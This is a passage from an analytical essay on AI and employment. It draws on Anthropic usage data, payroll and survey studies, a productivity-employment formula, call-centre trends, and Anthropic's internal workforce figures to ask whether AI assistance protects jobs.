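API requests look more automated than chats largely because software typically sends them and handles the answers. In a chat, a person reads the answer and can reply, but when a company's software sends Claude a bill and passes on its decision, nobody in the exchange can ask for a revision. Companies also have the most reason to build such software for tasks they want done in bulk. Office and administrative tasks, for example, rose by 3 percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13% of API traffic.

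The 77% is roughly an upper limit on the share of those API requests in which AI replaced someone, not the share of business tasks in which it did. If the software shows Claude's answer to a clerk, who approves or changes it before the company pays, that review happens in another program, and the API record looks the same as if the company had paid without review. The figure does show that companies were building systems in which Claude completes a step without conversation, which a purely collaborative use of AI would not require.

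### How a new product moves the figures

The automated share of chats can change when some work moves to another product, even if people use AI in the same way as before. Suppose 40 of 100 chats are about coding, of which 30 are automated, and the other 60 are about other matters, of which 20 are automated. The automated share is 50%. Half of the coding chats then move to a new coding tool, with the same mix of automated and other use. Of the 80 chats that remain, 35 are automated, or 44%.

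Claude Code, which runs through the API, has drawn programming away from chat. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% in the API. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a separate task. One programmer's afternoon can therefore produce many API records, with a different mix of labels than a single chat about the same program would produce.

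New features can also change how people use chat. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic introduced file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and stored instructions for recurring work. Anthropic thinks these may have encouraged more back-and-forth. The shift towards augmentation appeared in many kinds of work, so the departure of programmers can't fully explain it, but no experiment has isolated the effect of the features.

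The people using chat also change. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. In both months, fewer than half of conversations were for work. A change of a few points in the overall split may therefore reflect more personal use, such as questions about sports results, and is weak evidence about invoice clerks.

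Differences in how people use each product are better evidence of the developers' influence than the trend over time. Claude Code involved more autonomy than chat and Cowork for 26 of the 31 types of output that Anthropic compared in June 2026. About two-thirds of the overall gap came from people delegating more when producing the same type of output, and the rest came from differences in what they produced. However, people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, as with the blog posts discussed earlier.

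### Differences between users in similar jobs

Chat records don't normally include the user's occupation, so Anthropic asked users about their work in a survey launched in April 2026 and linked the answers to a sample of each person's sessions. About 9,700 people had enough sessions to be included.

Women made up 12% of this group. After adjusting for occupation, Anthropic found that the share of their sessions that counted as automation was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's. Women used Claude Code less, went back and forth with Claude more and spent more time in chat. Countries differed in a similar way. In August 2025, people in countries where few use Claude were more likely to hand it whole tasks than people in countries where many do, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks.

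The adjustment for occupation uses fairly broad groups, so men and women in the same group may still do different work. Neither sample represents workers in general. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees. But the results show that people in broadly similar jobs delegate to the same AI to different degrees, which adoption rates don't measure.

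### Matching conversations to tasks

Bick and colleagues think classifiers often assign the wrong task to chat records. O*NET's tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose. For example, when an economics professor analyses data for a paper, the O*NET task is "Research topics in area of expertise". A classifier given only the request to analyse data, without the user's occupation, may choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

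As a result, a few tasks with general-sounding names collect conversations from every kind of job. More than 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing written materials, although O*NET lists that task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of American workers. In records from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, 23% were classified as gathering information from physical or electronic sources. The ten largest tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat records, but only 22% in the survey.

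Bick and colleagues compared the sources by calculating each task's share of all AI use within each source. The correlations between sources were all below 0.4, where 0 would mean that the shares were unrelated and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly.

| | Claude | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Claude | | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| ChatGPT | | | 0.26 |

The sources would disagree somewhat even if every classifier were perfect, because they count different things. The number of chats about a task depends on how many people do it, what share of them use AI, and how many chats each use takes:

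chats = people doing the task × adoption rate × chats per use

Suppose 100 people check invoices and 20 negotiate contracts, and half of each group use AI. If each invoice checker who uses AI has one chat and each negotiator has ten, the records will show 50 chats about invoices and 100 about contracts. AI use will look twice as common for contracts, even though the adoption rates are identical. The companies also count use differently: OpenAI counts each message separately, whereas Anthropic and Microsoft count whole conversations.

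The survey is not a perfect standard for judging the chat records either. It may show a clerk who uses AI mainly to tidy up letters ten activities that don't include writing, and it will then miss that use. The Claude data in the comparison also come from early 2025, before the survey began asking about tasks.

The disagreement is also less severe than the low correlations suggest. A single task accounts for 50% to 64% of the total squared difference between the survey and each set of records. When Bick and colleagues compared the sources' rankings of tasks, which reduces the influence of a few very large ones, the correlation with the survey rose to 0.57 for Claude, 0.40 for ChatGPT and 0.35 for Copilot. The sources agree moderately well on which tasks people often use AI for, but poorly on how much a few of those tasks dominate.

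Bick and colleagues' criticism most weakens the figures for particular occupations. If thousands of letters by clerks and lawyers are counted as editors' work, editors will seem to use AI far more than they do, and clerks and lawyers will seem to use it less than they do. This weakens WORKBank's comparison between workers' wishes and their occupations' share of Claude conversations. The criticism matters much less for the overall split between automation and augmentation, because each conversation's label depends on how the conversation went, not on whose job it belonged to.

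### What each instrument would record

An exposure score is the same for every invoice clerk. A task survey and Claude's records would each show some differences between the following five clerks but not others.

| How the invoice gets checked | Task survey | Claude's records |
|---|---|---|
| Company software sends the bill to Claude and pays on its verdict | The clerk no longer ticks the task | API, automation |
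| The software shows Claude's verdict to a clerk, who approves or changes it | Use, if the clerk knows it is generative AI | API, automation |
| The clerk asks for a verdict in chat, then checks it against the files | Use | Chat, automation |
| The clerk decides, then asks Claude in chat to look for mistakes | Use | Chat, augmentation |
| The clerk works without AI | No use | Nothing |

The survey is better for finding out how many people do a task without AI, since those people don't appear in a company's chat records. The records are better for distinguishing requests for an answer from requests for a second opinion. Neither reliably shows whether anyone checked the result before using it, although that check separates replacement from assistance in the first three rows. Anthropic's linked survey could fill much of this gap for chat users by adding a question about what they did with the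 answer.

Bick and colleagues surveyed individuals across many employers, so nobody can tell whether a clerk who never uses AI refused it or works where the company forbids it. Surveying ten clerks at each of several hundred companies would help show whether workers or employers decide. If clerks at the same company gave similar answers but companies differed, employers would probably be deciding. If clerks differed from their colleagues almost as much as from clerks elsewhere, the choice would be mostly the workers' own.

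## Whether assistance with a task protects the job

Helping workers with a task does not necessarily protect their jobs, though much of the argument about who decides between replacing and assisting workers assumes that assistance is better for jobs. Once the clerks on the invoice team were approving the tool's drafts, each of them had help with the task, but the company needed about three clerks instead of five to handle the same number of invoices. If assistance lowers the cost of the work and this attracts enough extra work, a company can instead end up employing more people.

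### A rule for productivity and employment

A short calculation shows how much extra work is needed to protect jobs. Let A be a worker's hourly output with the tool divided by their hourly output before it. A 25% gain in productivity means A = 1.25. Suppose wages stay the same, labour is the company's only cost, and the company passes all its savings on to customers.

1. Each unit now takes 1/A as much labour, so its price falls to 1/A of the old price. With A = 1.25, that is a fall of 20%.
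2. Customers buy more at the lower price. Economists call the strength of this response the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. Sales rise to A^e times their old level.
3. The company needs labour equal to its sales divided by output per hour, which is A^e / A.

The result is a simple rule:

employment after / employment before = A^(e−1)

For a company that starts with 100 workers and sells 100 units a day, a 25% productivity gain has these effects:

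| How strongly sales respond to price (e) | Units sold | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

Employment therefore falls by about 11% if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1 and rises by 25% if e is 2. Invoice checking has a low e, because a manufacturer doesn't receive more bills when checking them gets cheaper. Software may have a higher e, since many companies would commission programs they can't afford now if prices fell.

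The formula has no term for whether a tool replaces or assists workers. Suppose each unit takes an hour of work. One tool takes over a 12-minute task completely, and another helps workers with every task, cutting the total time to 48 minutes. Both tools give A = 1.25 and have the same effect on the number of workers, though they may still affect skills and pay differently.

Most departures from the rule's assumptions leave employment lower than the rule implies. If labour is only half of the company's costs, a 25% gain in productivity lowers the price by 10%. Even if e is 2, sales rise by only 23%, and employment falls by about 1% instead of rising by 25%. If the company keeps the whole saving as profit, its price and sales don't change, and it needs 20% fewer workers whatever the value of e. But a tool that also improves the product can attract customers without a price cut.

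The value of e also depends on whether it is measured for one company or for the whole industry. If only one company cuts its price, it can take customers from rivals, so its own e may be well above 1 even if total sales of the product barely rise. A comparison of firms with and without a tool can therefore show job gains at the firms that have it even when the industry as a whole loses jobs.

### AI help for customer-support agents

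Customer support is a useful occupation to follow because researchers have measured how much AI helps its workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied agents whose software suggested replies during customer conversations. The agents could ignore the suggestions and were still responsible for solving the problem, so this was assistance by almost any definition. According to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times column by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, AI raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15%, and less experienced agents gained the most. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 5,000 agents and put the gain at 14%.

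With 15% higher productivity, a company can resolve the same number of issues with 13% fewer hours of work. It needs as many agents as before only if they have 15% more issues to resolve. Customers usually contact support because something has gone wrong, and a fall in the company's costs won't make them do so more often. That suggests a low e. A company could still use the saving to shorten queues or to offer help by chat where it used to offer only a web page. The study measured agents' hourly output, so it can't show which effect is larger.

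Employment figures suggest that the extra work has not kept up. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, puts the world's call-centre headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Revelio compared each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier, and headcount fell only in the latest eight of the 70 comparisons. The decline began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other white-collar work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while the other work kept growing.

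The timing fits an effect of AI, and the comparison with other office work makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. But AI could have caused the fall in two ways, and headcounts alone don't show which one did. Human agents with better tools may each be handling more customers, or chatbots may be answering customers on their own. Revelio quotes the chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, saying that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. A cut that large would probably require chatbots to handle many conversations alone. The decline is therefore only weak evidence that assistance itself has reduced employment, though it is better evidence that making agents more productive did not protect the occupation.

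Call-centre agents' experience led few of them to better jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where their median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seems to contradict this picture. According to the industry's own association, contact-centre and business-process companies there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million. That is growth of about 3.7%. Punongbayan points out that such totals don't isolate the effect of AI, because companies may eliminate some positions while adding others, and might have hired more without AI.

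Both sets of figures can be right, because Philippine employment can grow while the world total falls if foreign companies move support work there from places with higher wages. In the rule, e is higher for one country's suppliers than for the whole industry because they can win work from elsewhere. AI may speed up the move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps with language. Fortune also cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%.

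However, the two sources don't measure quite the same thing. The Philippine figure includes outsourced office work other than call centres, and it stops at the end of 2025, while Revelio's steepest fall came in its most recent quarter. The Philippine industry's target for 2028 was also 2.5 million workers across all its segments, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Punongbayan regards this partly as a correction of an overambitious target, and notes that proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also discourage hiring.

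### Young workers in American payroll records

One occupation can be unusual, so it helps to compare many. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then compared employment growth by age.

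Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so the records show no general collapse of exposed work. The difference was much larger among people aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.

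Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested whether the kind of AI use mattered for employment growth. They used Anthropic's labels for conversations with Claude to give each occupation separate scores for automation, augmentation and overall use, and estimated how employment growth varied with all three scores at once.

| Age | Employment growth where automation is more common | Employment growth where augmentation is more common |
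|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 9.8 points lower | No clear difference |
| 26–30 | 3.6 points lower | No clear difference |
| 31–40 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 41–49 | No clear difference | 2.4 points higher |

"More common" means one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between occupations. When the labels come from newer conversations, the figure for the youngest group is 8.4 points, and workers in their thirties also show small losses.

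This is the best evidence that assistance protects jobs, because it separates the two kinds of use and finds losses among young workers only with automation. But it supports a weaker claim than people often have in mind, since augmentation went with neither clear losses nor clear gains for young workers. The labels are also unreliable for individual occupations, because they don't reflect any checking done outside the chat and often link a conversation to a task from the wrong occupation. Such errors would usually hide a real pattern if they were random, but they could create a false one if they were systematic.

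The pattern may also reflect which tasks are easy to hand over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces written knowledge, which beginners bring from college, more readily than knowledge gained through years of practice. Using rough measures of both, they found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on written knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on practice. The first result largely disappears when they account for how many workers in the occupation have degrees, but the second remains.

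If this explanation is right, whether assistance with a task protects a job depends on whose job it is. As in Gans's model of bundled tasks, when a senior lawyer uses AI to draft a contract, the firm may not hire the junior lawyer who would have written the first draft.

### How hiring can fall without layoffs

Few young workers in exposed occupations seem to have lost jobs they already had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, and that the likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The employment gap between these occupations came from hiring, as it did at the 58 companies whose staff Anthropic interviewed.

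A company can shrink without dismissing anyone if it hires fewer people than leave. Suppose a company employs 100 people aged 22 to 25 in customer support, and each year 40 of them resign or turn 26. It has to hire 40 people a year to stay at 100. An AI tool then lets it do the same work with 90, so it hires only 30 that year. Hiring falls by 25% and employment in the age group by 10%. The following year 36 people leave the group and the company hires 36, so hiring partly recovers but employment stays at 90.

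The youngest age group shows such a change first because almost all its members are recent hires. A group aged 41 to 49 gains people every year even without hiring, because colleagues turn 41. Applicants who don't get jobs are also harder to see than dismissed employees because they never appear in the company's records.

Pay differed much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries diverged little between more and less exposed occupations, and that starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. Base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs, so employers may have adjusted pay in ways the records miss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found some signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

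### The dispute over the cause

The payroll study first appeared in August 2025 and reported a relative decline of 13%. A later version reported 16%, and the latest reports 19%. These figures don't track the growth of the gap, because the first two adjust for shocks to individual firms and the latest does not. Measured by the latest method throughout, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The August 2026 revision also improved the matching of job titles to occupations and filled in many missing ones. These changes barely affected the simple comparison but had a larger effect on the estimates that adjust for firms.

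Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. Among other differences, exposed occupations more often need a degree, pay well and allow people to work from home. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. To see how much such differences matter, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms with records going back to 2018, allowing for each difference in turn.

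| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points, too imprecise to rule out zero |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation, and removing technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Education is harder to dismiss. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, which could have made employers less keen on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without that control as the two ends of a range. About half the gap depends on which interpretation is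 right.

Critics also point to the timing. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations was already rising in early 2022. No earlier AI product could plausibly have affected office administrators, engineers and lawyers at once, so something else must have started the rise. The risk also did not keep rising from 2023 to 2025, although one would expect it to if AI were spreading through these occupations and displacing people.

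The payroll records also show that young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well at the start of the pandemic, when their lead over those in the least exposed grew by about 13 points. That lead has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the first 13 points of the fall had returned exposed occupations to their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. The other 17 points came later and took them below that position, whereas a simple recovery from the pandemic boom should have stopped there.

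Unemployment risk and payroll headcounts measure different things, so both can be accurate. A graduate whom no law firm hires may take a job in a shop and never count as an unemployed legal worker. So a fall in hiring could reduce the number of young people in an occupation without changing its unemployment much. This weakens the second part of the critics' argument more than the first, because it doesn't explain why unemployment risk rose before ChatGPT.

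The size of the gap outside ADP's customers is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points among young workers in the ADP sample, but by 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The smaller gap is within the survey's margin of error. Results from the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 points in each, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may account for part of the difference.

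A decline in hiring for young office workers appears real, and AI is a plausible contributor. The fall was sharpest in the states where people use Claude most relative to the workforce, which supports this view. But the evidence doesn't establish that the 19% figure holds for all young Americans in exposed jobs.

### Chatbot users in Denmark

Danish records can show whether the employers that use AI are the ones hiring fewer people, which occupational averages can't. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, software development, accounting and teaching. The late-2024 round had about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. With Statistics Denmark, they linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

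Chatbot users' earnings changed about as much after November 2022 as those of similar non-users. In 2024, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users without encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more, but the same differences existed before ChatGPT and didn't grow afterwards. Estimates from this comparison rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

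Employers still had a large influence on use. Among workers whose employers didn't encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training, 41% had used one at work. The figure was 76% with encouragement alone, 69% with only training, 57% with only a company chatbot and 93% with all three. Daily use was 7% with no initiative, 18% with encouragement and 28% with all three. Employers didn't encourage chatbots at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of workplace. But firms' age, size, productivity and similar characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Similar employers made different choices, and their staff used chatbots differently, which supports the view that employers' decisions affect use.

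About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, while fewer than 10% took longer breaks. A worker who fills a saved hour with other work has the same recorded hours and usually the same pay. Some of that work was new. Where the employer had no chatbot initiative, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 17% where it had one. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on tasks like these, but not all of them add something that customers want. For many teachers, the new task was detecting homework that pupils had written with AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work because of AI.

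Early-career employment also fell in Denmark in several of the exposed occupations, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the data rule out an effect larger than a third of a point. Since 43% of workplaces did so, the effect at those workplaces could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the fall.

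This counts against the idea that firms using chatbots had already replaced many young Danes by 2024, but it doesn't rule out every effect of AI. An employer might stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people later, and it would count as a non-adopter until it introduced the tool. A firm might also lose business to a rival that uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard consider both possibilities and think the second effect is small because adopters hadn't grown.

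The short period is a larger limitation. Bonin and colleagues followed Danish firms for another year and found that employment at adopters had fallen behind by late 2025. The extra year may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies define adoption differently, one by whether a workplace encourages chatbots and the other by whether a firm uses AI. Even so, finding no effect in 2024 is weak evidence about 2026, when AI could do far more of an office worker's tasks without help.

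Assistance may help workers move to a new job more than it helps them keep their current one. By December 2024, chatbot users' hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of the users had recently moved into that occupation. The earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots could make such moves easier by supplying knowledge that newcomers lack. But people who have just changed occupation may also turn to a chatbot because the work is new to them, and people often switch jobs for higher pay.

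### What firms report and expect

Researchers can also ask firms directly what AI has done to headcount. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services and now asks about any business function.

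An AI supplement to the same survey asked about workers' tasks and employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% of firms, apparently those that use AI, used it to augment tasks, while only 2% reported that it had reduced employment. These percentages are reassuring, but a company with 50,000 employees counts the same in them as one with five. A firm that grew from 100 people to 105 but would have grown to 110 without AI might also truthfully report no reduction.

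The Census researchers found that employment declines were associated with firms using AI in business functions and investing in operations to support it. Once they accounted for these factors, the researchers found no association between declines and workers' own use of AI for tasks. Asking a chatbot for help probably threatens a clerk's job less than the company rebuilding its invoice department around AI does. The association doesn't prove this, since firms already cutting staff may have been more willing to reorganise.

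Executives elsewhere also report little change so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports how nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% saw no effect on sales per employee. If a technology hasn't yet raised productivity, we can't expect it to have changed employment much through the rule, whatever the value of e.

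The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both happen, employment has to fall by about 0.6%, close to the 0.7% fall the executives predicted. Yotzov and colleagues calculate that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. Under the rule's assumptions, the expected rises in output and productivity imply that e is about 0.6. The executives evidently didn't expect lower costs to bring in enough extra business to keep everyone employed, perhaps because they planned to keep some of the savings.

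American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Executives know more about hiring plans, so their forecast deserves more weight. But they have been wrong about new technologies before, and these answers predate much of AI's progress in 2026.

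## Whether better AI and competition leave employers less choice

The managers at Cabot and at the companies that use Claude had some freedom to decide how to divide work between people and machines, but that freedom may not last. Competition could put employers that choose a more expensive arrangement at a disadvantage. Better AI could also make one arrangement so much cheaper that no employer would seriously consider another.

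### The selection argument

Suppose two bookkeeping firms charge $3 for each invoice they check. At the first firm, clerks approve an AI tool's drafts, and each invoice costs the firm $2.80, including the cost of errors. At the second, the tool works alone and the cost is $1.80. The second firm then cuts its price to $2.50. If the first firm matches that price, it loses 30 cents on every invoice, and if it doesn't, it loses clients, so it has to copy its rival or close. Five years later, all bookkeeping firms will be using the tool in the same way.

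Economists call this process selection. It works even if managers are bad at estimating costs, because firms that pick the cheaper arrangement by luck also survive. Researchers who find variety among employers soon after a technology arrives may therefore be looking before selection has had time to reduce it. Autor, Levy and Murnane limited their claim about Cabot to the short run.

Competition does not have to favour replacement, since the cheapest arrangement may have people doing more. But Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, expect companies to lean towards replacement because it promises quick savings. Once one company automates to cut costs, its rivals have to follow. In time they may all lose the skilled people they would need to change their processes again.

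### Why similar firms stay different

Firms that make the same product differ widely in efficiency, which they would not if competition quickly drove out the less efficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is above 5. *Why do Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries?* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2010) puts the American gap in output per employee at about fourfold, and differences in equipment and other inputs explain only half of it.

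Some of this could be measurement error. Researchers usually know a plant's revenue rather than how many goods it made, so a plant that can charge high prices looks efficient. But Syverson notes that the differences are even larger where researchers can count physical output.

On average, a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next. If leads kept shrinking at that rate, a plant would lose half its lead within about one to three years, so individual plants do catch up and fall back. The industry stays unequal because new gaps open as old ones close. More productive firms are also more likely to survive in nearly every country and industry researchers have studied, but this selection is too slow or too weak to make firms alike.

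Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American factories and found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the differences in productivity, twice as much as information technology did. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen put management's share at about 30%. In the factory survey, 40% of the variation in management was between plants that belonged to the same firm, even though a head office can see both plants' accounts and order one to copy the other. Differences within a firm, like those between Cabot's two floors, are therefore less unusual than they might seem.

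Managers also fail to make some profitable changes. PEDL (2017), a research programme on businesses in poorer countries, describes a randomised trial in which manufacturers received consulting that cost about $250,000 per firm. The consulting raised a typical firm's profits by $325,000 in the first year. If managers overlook gains of this size from established methods, they could easily overlook a better way to use a new AI tool.

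Competition does reduce such waste. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Bloom and Van Reenen say that strong competition removes the worst-managed firms and pushes others to improve. Relatively few American firms are very badly managed, while many in Brazil and India are. None of these studies looked at whether firms used machines to replace or assist workers. They make it plausible that employers can keep a more expensive arrangement for years, but they don't show how many do.

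Competition eliminates whole firms rather than individual tasks, which is another reason to expect variety. For example, a manufacturer with costs of $50 million a year might have clerks check 60,000 invoices at $2.50 each, for a total of $150,000, or 0.3% of its costs. Even if a rival did the same work for nothing, the manufacturer's disadvantage would be small, and it could more than make up for it by running its factory slightly better. A bookkeeping firm lacks this protection because checking invoices is its whole business. Competitive selection should therefore be strongest among outsourcing companies, and a manufacturer that sends its invoices to one exposes the task to pressure it did not face in-house.

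When two arrangements cost about the same, competition doesn't push employers toward either one. In the earlier example of errors and review, AI alone and AI with review cost the same when an error costs about $167, and their costs stay within 10% of each other for errors that cost roughly $145 to $192. An employer in that range can keep using either arrangement. However, the range is narrow, and a cheaper or more accurate tool would shift it.

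### How assistance prepares the way for replacement

Some improvements in AI come from the workers it assists. Raisch and Krakowski argue that assistance and replacement each lead to the other over time. A company can immediately automate a task that follows explicit rules, such as completing invoices. For other tasks, an expert first has to work with the system, correct its output and discard coincidental patterns. After enough of this work, the company may have a model that works without the expert.

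Suppose the invoice clerk has reviewed 10,000 drafts and caught all 600 of the tool's mistakes. Of these, 500 were among 2,000 bills from new suppliers, and 100 were among 8,000 bills from regular ones. The company can now let the tool handle regular suppliers' bills without review, with an error rate of 1.25%, and keep the clerk for new suppliers' bills, where the error rate is 25%. The company learned from the clerk's corrections which part of the work it could automate, even though the software had not improved.

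Raisch and Krakowski describe two cases. At the bank JP Morgan Chase, experienced recruiters spent a year working with an AI system to identify what predicted job candidates' later performance and to remove biased predictors. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers worked for two years with a system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for combinations that might appeal to particular customers. The perfumers confirmed or rejected its suggestions until the company considered the model good enough to generate ideas for formulas by itself.

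When a technology replaces workers in one task, it can also assist them in related tasks. Symrise's perfumers now tell the system what a customer wants, choose among the formulas it proposes and use it to adjust the doses, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. A company may also have to bring people back into a task when conditions change. If the bank starts to need data scientists, records of its past employees won't help it much in deciding whom to hire, and recruiters will have to work through the problem with the system again.

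These two cases show that the sequence can happen, but not how often. General-purpose AI may shorten it. Raisch and Krakowski wrote in 2021 that a machine could do only the task it had been trained for. That is no longer true, and a company that buys a current model may not need two years of an expert's corrections. But the sequence may not be inevitable, since chat records show that experienced users of Claude handed over whole tasks less often than newer users did.

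If the argument is right, an employer's decision to assist workers may be less permanent than it looks. This also affects which approach people prefer. Raisch and Krakowski note that managers whose jobs are at risk tend to prefer assistance, while owners who want efficiency tend to prefer automation. A clerk who understands the process has a reason to keep some corrections out of the record.

### Employment at Anthropic

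Anthropic's staff use its AI models heavily, which makes the company a good place to look for the effects of more capable AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied its workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary, they used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 long interviews.

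By August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that three agents running side by side for one hour count as three hours, and that hours are not the same as output. The six-to-one ratio therefore does not mean that six-sevenths of the work had moved to machines.

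Code changes per engineer increased about fivefold in six months, and the company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers were no more likely to delete or reverse the agents' code than code written by people. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random. Some engineers may have turned to agents just when they started projects that needed a lot of code.

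The main limit on the agents was human attention. About 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions with Claude passed while agents waited for a person to respond, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, picks out the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their agents:

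| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which implies that an engineer's agents produce more than 6 million words a week. Someone reading full time would get through less than a tenth of them. Much of this text may not need to be read, but engineers who are formally responsible for their agents' work cannot have checked most of what the agents wrote, so it is hard to call all of that work assistance.

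Employees responded by shifting toward managing AI, and the share of their Claude sessions spent on "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and writing instructions for them, rose from 10% to 22%. One team that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website handed that work to AI and began writing prompts and tests for Claude instead. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025.

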